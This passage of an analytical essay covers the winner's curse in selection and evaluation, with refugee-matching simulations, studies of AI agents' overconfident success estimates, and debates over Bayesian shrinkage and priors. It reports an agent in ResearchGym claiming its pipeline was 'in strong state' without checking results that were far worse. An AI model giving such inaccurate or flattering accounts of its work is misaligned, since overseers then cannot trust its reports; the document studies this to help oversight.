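A developer can also produce an inflated score by trying many instructions for one AI system and reporting the best result, much as Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops overstated their own gains. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found experimentally that reporting the winner's score could change whether a tuned system appeared better than the default. They propose fixing a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splitting a separate set of questions in two, using one part to choose a candidate and the other to score it.

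### Judging a policy with a predictive model

Held-out data doesn't help if the overseer sees only predictions about it. Researchers often use past data to train a model that predicts what each possible decision would achieve. They then use the model to find a better policy, such as a rule for which patients should get a treatment. To report how much the policy would help, they need to know what would have happened under decisions that nobody made, and many estimate this with a predictive model too.

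Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked for papers of this kind in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. Of the 55 they found, 53 used a predictive model to judge the new policy, and 35 of those used exactly the same model that had chosen the policy. Most of the 53 included no justification for this method. The justifications that did appear were usually that the model was accurate (25 papers) or that its results were stable (19).

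Bastani and colleagues tested how wrong such reports could be by simulating the problem US agencies face in assigning refugees to cities. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and others had proposed that an algorithm could raise employment by sending refugees where they were most likely to find work. In the simulation, each refugee's chance of finding a job was the average of two numbers, one for the refugee and one for the city, so a given city affected every refugee's chances equally. Because every city was full, reassigning refugees could change who got a job but not the expected number employed.

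Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 new ones to 43 locations. With the type of model from the 2018 study, which combines many small decision trees, the reported gain in employment was around 60%, but the true gain was zero. Two other types of model also produced estimates of gains that didn't exist. These were smaller than the first type's in this simulation but larger in other versions of it.

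The models' predictions were fairly accurate on new refugees, but that accuracy is an average over assignments like past ones. The algorithm searches for the combinations of refugee and city with the highest predictions, and many of those predictions are too high.

Bastani and colleagues also give an example that can be put in terms of a drug. Suppose the benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fits past data from random doses very well, with a typical error of about 6. But the line keeps rising, so an agent using it picks the maximum dose and expects a benefit of 99.5, when the patient actually gets no benefit.

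Training a second model on separate data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every similar model would make it. Separate data only removes errors caused by chance in a single dataset.

The mistake can occur even when the model can represent the truth. In another example, a person's chance of success depends on a single characteristic, and nearly everyone in the past went to city B, so the data provide little evidence of whether the characteristic helps everywhere or only in B. *Regularization*, a standard technique that keeps a model from fitting noise, splits the effect evenly between these two possibilities. The model therefore predicts a gain from sending some people to city A when there is none, and a model trained on new data will usually do the same.

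The overseer can avoid the inflated number by looking at actual outcomes. If past assignments were random, some refugees will have gone to the city that the algorithm now recommends for them. *Inverse probability weighting* uses only these refugees' outcomes and gives more weight to those who were less likely to go there. The estimate is unbiased if the assignment probabilities are right and the evaluation data played no part in choosing the policy. But with 43 locations, few refugees will have gone to the recommended one, so the estimates vary a lot.

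After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, the refugee-matching researchers tried this on real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They first used the data, predictions and assignments from the 2018 study, in which about 34% of the refugees had found work. Using the predictive model, they estimated the gain from better assignment at 12.5 to 13.2 percentage points. Weighting actual outcomes, with or without the predictions, gave estimates of 9.6 to 20.7 points. On newer data, the model's estimates were 6.5 to 8.4 points, while the weighted estimates ranged from 1.6 to 19.7.

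Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original results. They suggest that their models avoided it by pulling extreme predictions towards the average, as shrinkage does, and that the models may even have underestimated the gain.

These results make it unlikely that better assignment would achieve nothing, as it does in the simulation, but the size of the gain remains very uncertain. For the original data, 3 of the 12 confidence intervals based on outcomes include zero. Another runs from 1.1 to 20.6 points, so a prediction of 13.2 could still be several times too high. The simulation shows that a model can predict a large gain when there is none, so an overseer needs evidence from outcomes before trusting the figure. Bastani and colleagues say it doesn't show that the real policies are ineffective.

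### AI agents' stated chances of success

An AI agent may also tell its overseer how likely its work is to succeed. If it wrote several solutions and submitted the one it rated highest, selection would inflate that rating. But an agent may be overconfident about all of its solutions, and correcting for selection wouldn't fix that.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on 100 difficult software problems. Each model wrote one patch (a change to the code) per problem. A separate copy of the model estimated the chance of success before any work began, after reading the patch, or after being told to look for bugs in it.

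| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after reading the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Choosing the best of several finished patches can't explain the overestimates, because there was only one patch per problem and the estimates were already too high before that patch was written. Models favouring their own work doesn't explain them either, because in a smaller test GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and all of the ratings were too high.

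The estimates were also a poor guide to which patches worked. Given one patch that worked and one that failed, GPT would rate the working one higher 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. An overseer with records of past results could scale the estimates down until they were right on average, but would still learn little about which patches to accept. If an agent wrote ten patches and submitted the one it rated highest, that patch would probably be hardly better than the others, but its rating would be even more inflated.

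The study can't rule out selection within a single attempt. An agent may consider several approaches while writing a patch and keep the one that looks best. Kaddour and colleagues didn't measure how much this added to the agent's confidence.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, come closer to ruling this out. They asked language models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. They also switched off the hidden reasoning in which some models could have worked out a solution first, so the models had little opportunity to compare several answers. Every model still overestimated its average success rate. Selection among tasks can't explain this, because the average covers all the tasks, not just those the model chose to attempt.

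In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline a series of nine contracts. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the tasks were chosen so that a model could solve about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, came to accept only about half, and earned more. An overseer who took the stated chances at face value would accept too many contracts, as GPT-4.1 did.

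Some optimistic reports aren't based on any measurement that selection could inflate. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, describes an agent trying to improve a reinforcement-learning method. The agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. It made such claims after changing the code or starting a new run, without first checking the results.

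Researchers could separate the effect of selection from general overconfidence by having an agent rate all its candidate solutions and then testing every one. Suppose the agent gives its candidates an average 60% chance of success and 30% succeed, while it gives the ones it submits an average 85% chance and 40% succeed. The ratings are 30 points too high for all candidates and 45 points too high for the submitted ones, so selection accounts for the extra 15 points.

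Researchers would also need to account for task difficulty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a single score for all predictions mixes foresight with the difficulty of the task and how far the agent has got in it. An agent that predicts lower chances of success on hard tasks may look good at predicting failure, even if it can't tell which of its attempts at the same task will fail. Its ratings would then not help an overseer choose between several attempts at one task.

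## Does correcting the estimate also improve the decision?

A corrected estimate gives an overseer a better idea of what to expect from a plan, but it may not lead to a better plan, because a method that estimates the chosen option's value well can still be bad at choosing the best option.

Berman and colleagues tested this in 2026 with simulated experiments that each split 20 to 100 people equally between two treatments. The true difference between the treatments ranged from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes. They judged each method on regret and on six measures of its estimate. These were the average error, the average squared error and how often the 95% confidence interval contained the truth, each measured against both the winner's true value and the best treatment's.

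No method was best in every case. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting had the smallest average error. When they differed by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, cross-fitting and the bootstrap both did well. The bootstrap resamples the data many times to estimate the likely bias, then subtracts it. For differences of 0.8 standard deviations or more, Berman and colleagues recommend the uncorrected averages for every target.

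For regret, they recommend the uncorrected averages whenever the treatments differ at all. If the treatments differ by Δ, individual outcomes have standard deviation σ and n people receive each treatment, the expected regret is

Δ × Φ(−Δ / (σ√(2/n)))

The second factor is the chance of picking the worse treatment, which is 5.7% with 20 people per treatment and a difference of half a standard deviation between treatments. If the experimenter sets aside half of the people to estimate the winner's value, only 10 per treatment are left for choosing the winner, and the chance of a wrong choice rises to 13.2%.

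The experimenter can avoid this by choosing with all the data and using cross-fitting only to estimate the winner's value. The cross-fitted value will then be slightly too low on average, because it reflects choices made with half of the data. The bootstrap also doesn't change the choice, because it only adjusts the winner's estimate afterwards.

Berman and colleagues also ran a simulation matched to a commercial testing platform. It compared 2 to 10 versions of a web page, and 82% of the versions had no effect. Choosing by the uncorrected averages again gave the lowest regret, although other methods estimated the winner's value better. Correction might still help an agent choose in other settings. In this simulation, each version had the same number of visitors, so the estimates were about equally noisy and correction had little chance to improve the ranking.

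Correction can even prevent a good decision by making the estimate more variable. Suppose one challenger is clearly the best of several and is 3 points better than a default of known value. The company adopts it only if its measured lead is at least 1.645 times the standard error. With all the data, the standard error is 1 point and the company adopts the challenger 91% of the time. If the company corrects the estimate by using half of the data to pick the challenger and the other half to test it, the standard error in the test is 1.41 points and the company adopts it only 68% of the time.

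### Shrinkage against lower bounds

When some options are noisier than others, different corrections can lead to different choices. An agent could shrink each estimate towards a prior or subtract a multiple of its noise's standard deviation, then pick the option with the highest result. Subtracting 1.645 standard deviations gives a *lower bound* that, before anyone has seen the estimate, has a 95% chance of being below the option's true value.

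Here are four projects from the usual population (average 10, spread 3):

| Project | Estimate | Noise | Corrected estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| B | 11 | 1 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| C | 24 | 4 | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| D | 17 | 1 | 16.3 | 15.4 |

If the choice is between A and B, shrinkage picks A and the lower bound picks B, which is worth 0.5 less than A on average. GiveWell rejected a similar percentile rule for being too cautious in this way. But if the choice is between C and D, the lower bound isn't cautious enough, and it picks C, which is worth 1.3 less than D on average. Once the agent has seen an estimate as extreme as 24, there is only a 16% chance that C is worth as much as its lower bound.

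The agent could instead calculate the bound from the corrected estimate and the remaining uncertainty. It would then pick D over C, but still pick B over A. That makes sense if the agent especially wants to avoid a bad result, but not if it wants the highest value on average.

The main attraction of the ordinary lower bound is that it doesn't require a prior. It also limits how much the agent can lose. Suppose each option's estimate is within some margin of its true value, and the agent subtracts that margin and picks the option with the highest result. The chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most twice its margin below its true value. So the agent loses at most twice the best option's margin, however noisy the other estimates are. An agent that picks the highest raw estimate can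 lose the best option's margin plus the chosen option's margin, which may be very large.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared three rules for an agent that has to choose using existing data: pick the option with the highest lower bound on its value, the highest raw estimate or the highest upper bound. They proved that all three have nearly the best possible worst-case regret, and that no rule can be close to the best on every problem. If the agent has measured every option equally often, all three rules pick the same option.

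Otherwise, the best rule depends on which options the agent has measured well. The lower bound works well if those options include a good one. If they are all bad, an agent using the lower bound picks one of them, and the upper bound does better. When Xiao and colleagues chose the well-measured options at random, the lower bound was the best rule in a growing share of problems as the number of options increased.

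An agent with a reliable prior can do better on average by correcting its estimates. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) recommends picking the option with the highest corrected estimate when the goal is average performance over many problems. This beat choosing by a lower bound in a simulation in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), but the simulated problems came from the agent's own prior, so the prior was right by construction.

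### Measuring the winner again

Measuring the winner again gives an unbiased estimate of its value without requiring a prior, but an agent can easily misuse that estimate. Suppose two projects from the usual population have estimates of 20 and 18, both with a noise of 4. The agent measures the winner again and gets 15. If it replaces the 20 with 15 and compares 15 with the runner-up's 18, it will switch to the runner-up.

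This is the same mistake as correcting only the winner's estimate. The new result is better than the 13.6 the agent should have expected. Averaging the two measurements gives 17.5 with a noise of 2.8, which raises the leader's corrected value to 14.0, while the runner-up's remains 12.9.

An agent that always made this comparison would switch 83% of the time and get 13.3 on average, which is less than the 13.6 it would get if it never measured again. An agent that combined both measurements and then corrected the result would switch only if the new measurement was below 10.9, and would get 13.8 on average.

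### The dispute over priors

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, by Luke Muehlhauser, calls it "rather straightforward" to solve the curse by combining each estimate with a prior and ranking the options by the result. In a 2019 essay for Coverage Critic, Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), called this solution a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple one that turns out to be worse. To choose between uncertain options, the agent now has to know how good such options usually are and how widely they vary.

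Christian Smith accepts that Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organisation with many past estimates and accurate measurements of their outcomes. But few charitable programs have such records, and new causes have none. Giving every possibility the same probability doesn't solve this, because ignorance isn't a probability distribution. Intuition may not provide a usable number either. Christian Smith might first put the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) at 1 in 10,000, reconsider and say 1 in 100, then compromise on 1 in 1,000.

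The essay instead recommends looking for options that seem good under several different models, consulting experts and funding projects whose results soon become visible.

In the online discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), one commenter replied that using several models doesn't avoid the curse, because the number of models that favour an option is itself a noisy score, and the option with the highest score has probably been lucky. titotal makes a similar point about gut feelings, which can be wrong in new ways. The commenter also argued that an agent torn between several priors can average them, and that an error in the estimated values is harmless if it doesn't change how the options rank.

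Smith and Winkler's proof that correction removes the expected disappointment holds for any prior, including an absurd one. It therefore shows only that the agent won't expect to be disappointed.

The same person described a case in which correcting with a wrong prior is worse than choosing at random. For example, suppose an agent wants the coin that lands heads most often. It knows that one coin lands heads 70% of the time. The other nine are fair, but the agent believes that each is equally likely to have any frequency of heads from 0% to 100%. It flips every coin twice. If one of the nine lands heads both times, its expected frequency under the agent's prior is 75%, so the agent prefers it to the 70% coin.

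In 92% of trials, at least one of the nine fair coins lands heads twice, so the agent picks the best coin only 8% of the time. Choosing at random would find the best coin 10% of the time, and choosing the coin with the most heads, with ties broken at random, would find it 19% of the time. An agent that ignored the flips would always pick the best coin.

The first commenter answered that the prior is at fault, not the Bayesian reasoning. That is true, but it doesn't help an agent that can't tell whether its prior is wrong.

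### Acting without a prior

Refusing to state a prior doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the charity evaluator in titotal's simulation doesn't know whether the speculative programs' true values have a spread of 100, like those of the grounded programs, or 400. The table shows how many lives the chosen program saves on average:

| Rule | Speculative spread is 100 | Speculative spread is 400 |
|---|---|---|
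| Highest raw estimate | 90 | 621 |
| Highest corrected estimate, assuming a spread of 100 | 157 | 457 |
| Highest corrected estimate, assuming a spread of 400 | 90 | 621 |
| Highest lower bound | 145 | 611 |

If the spread is really 400, an evaluator that assumes 100 saves 164 fewer lives than one that doesn't correct at all. It shrinks the speculative estimates so much that it picks a grounded program half the time.

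The first and third rules always lead to the same choice, because a spread of 400 gives both kinds of program a shrinkage factor of 0.8. So an evaluator that ranks programs by their raw estimates, without stating a prior, still acts as if it believed the speculative programs varied four times as widely as the grounded ones.

The lower bound is not the best rule in either case, but it comes close in both. That makes it attractive for an evaluator that knows how noisy its estimates are but not how widely the true values vary. It would do worse if the best programs were all speculative and only modestly better than the grounded ones, because the larger deduction for speculative programs could outweigh their advantage.

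Often the evaluator doesn't need an exact prior. Suppose it compares a speculative program with an estimate of 400 lives saved and a grounded one with an estimate of 150, and the average program of either kind saves no lives. The grounded program has a corrected value of 120, so the speculative one is better if its shrinkage factor is above 0.3. With a noise of 200, the evaluator only has to judge whether the spread among speculative programs is above or below 131. If it has no idea, it can't choose between the programs using its existing estimates and needs better evidence.

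### Learning the prior from the estimates

*Empirical Bayes* methods offer another answer to Christian Smith, because they estimate the prior from the options themselves. An agent that knows how noisy its estimates are can find the variance of the true values by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the estimates.

In *Shrink Responsibly*, Hull and Kolesár (2026) shrank estimates of how much each of 172 grades at elementary schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, raised its pupils' test scores. Before shrinking, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores. After subtracting the noise, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.109. They calculated that shrinking the estimates on this basis reduced the average squared error by 24%.

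Shrinkage reduces the average error even if the true values don't follow a normal distribution. But Hull and Kolesár also show that it makes the estimate worse for any option whose true value is more than √(2 + e²/s²) spreads from the mean. In the project population, this includes every project worth more than 15.8. So shrinkage does worst on the exceptional projects that an agent most wants to find. This affects the choice only if some estimates are noisier than others, because shrinkage can then move a poorly measured exceptional project below an ordinary one.

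The standard method also assumes that the amount of noise in an option's estimate is unrelated to the option's true value. This assumption fails if, for example, better schools attract more pupils and so have more precise estimates. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) found that shrinkage based on this assumption can lead to worse selections than the raw estimates. The paper proposes a method that doesn't rely on the assumption, and this method consistently selected better US neighbourhoods for economic mobility than standard shrinkage did.

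An agent can also check a selection rule without trusting the prior behind it. *Compound Selection Decisions* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate a rule's gain that works even if the rule's model of the true values is wrong. The agent can then choose the rule with the highest estimated gain.

The prior may not need to be very accurate if the agent only wants to choose well. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) proves that the regret from selecting with an estimated prior shrinks faster than the error in the estimated values. Imprecise estimates can still lead the agent to mix up two nearly equal options, but this does little harm.

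These methods resolve Christian Smith's objection when an agent has many comparable options and knows how noisy its estimates are. They don't help much when it has only a few unprecedented projects to choose from and nobody has measured the errors in estimates of their value. A rule that works well for one choice may also give no benefit over a long series of choices, as Hu and Tang found with their Bayesian threshold.

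How accurate a correction has to be depends on what the agent will do with the result:

| Decision | What the correction must get right | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one of several similar, equally noisy options | Order | Usually nothing more, because the raw order is already the best guess |
| Picking among options with unequal evidence or different priors | Order | Each option's own noise and prior |
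| Acting or abstaining, or replacing a default | Position against a bar | Which side of the bar the corrected value is on |
| Paying for another option or another measurement | Size of the likely improvement | The noise, the spread of true values and the price of looking |
| Setting or dividing a budget | Size of each value | How much each option is worth and how quickly its returns diminish |
| Using a later value to choose an earlier action | Order of the earlier actions | Whether some later values are more inflated than others |
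| Reporting to an overseer | Reported level | The noise, the prior and whether anyone has already corrected the figure |
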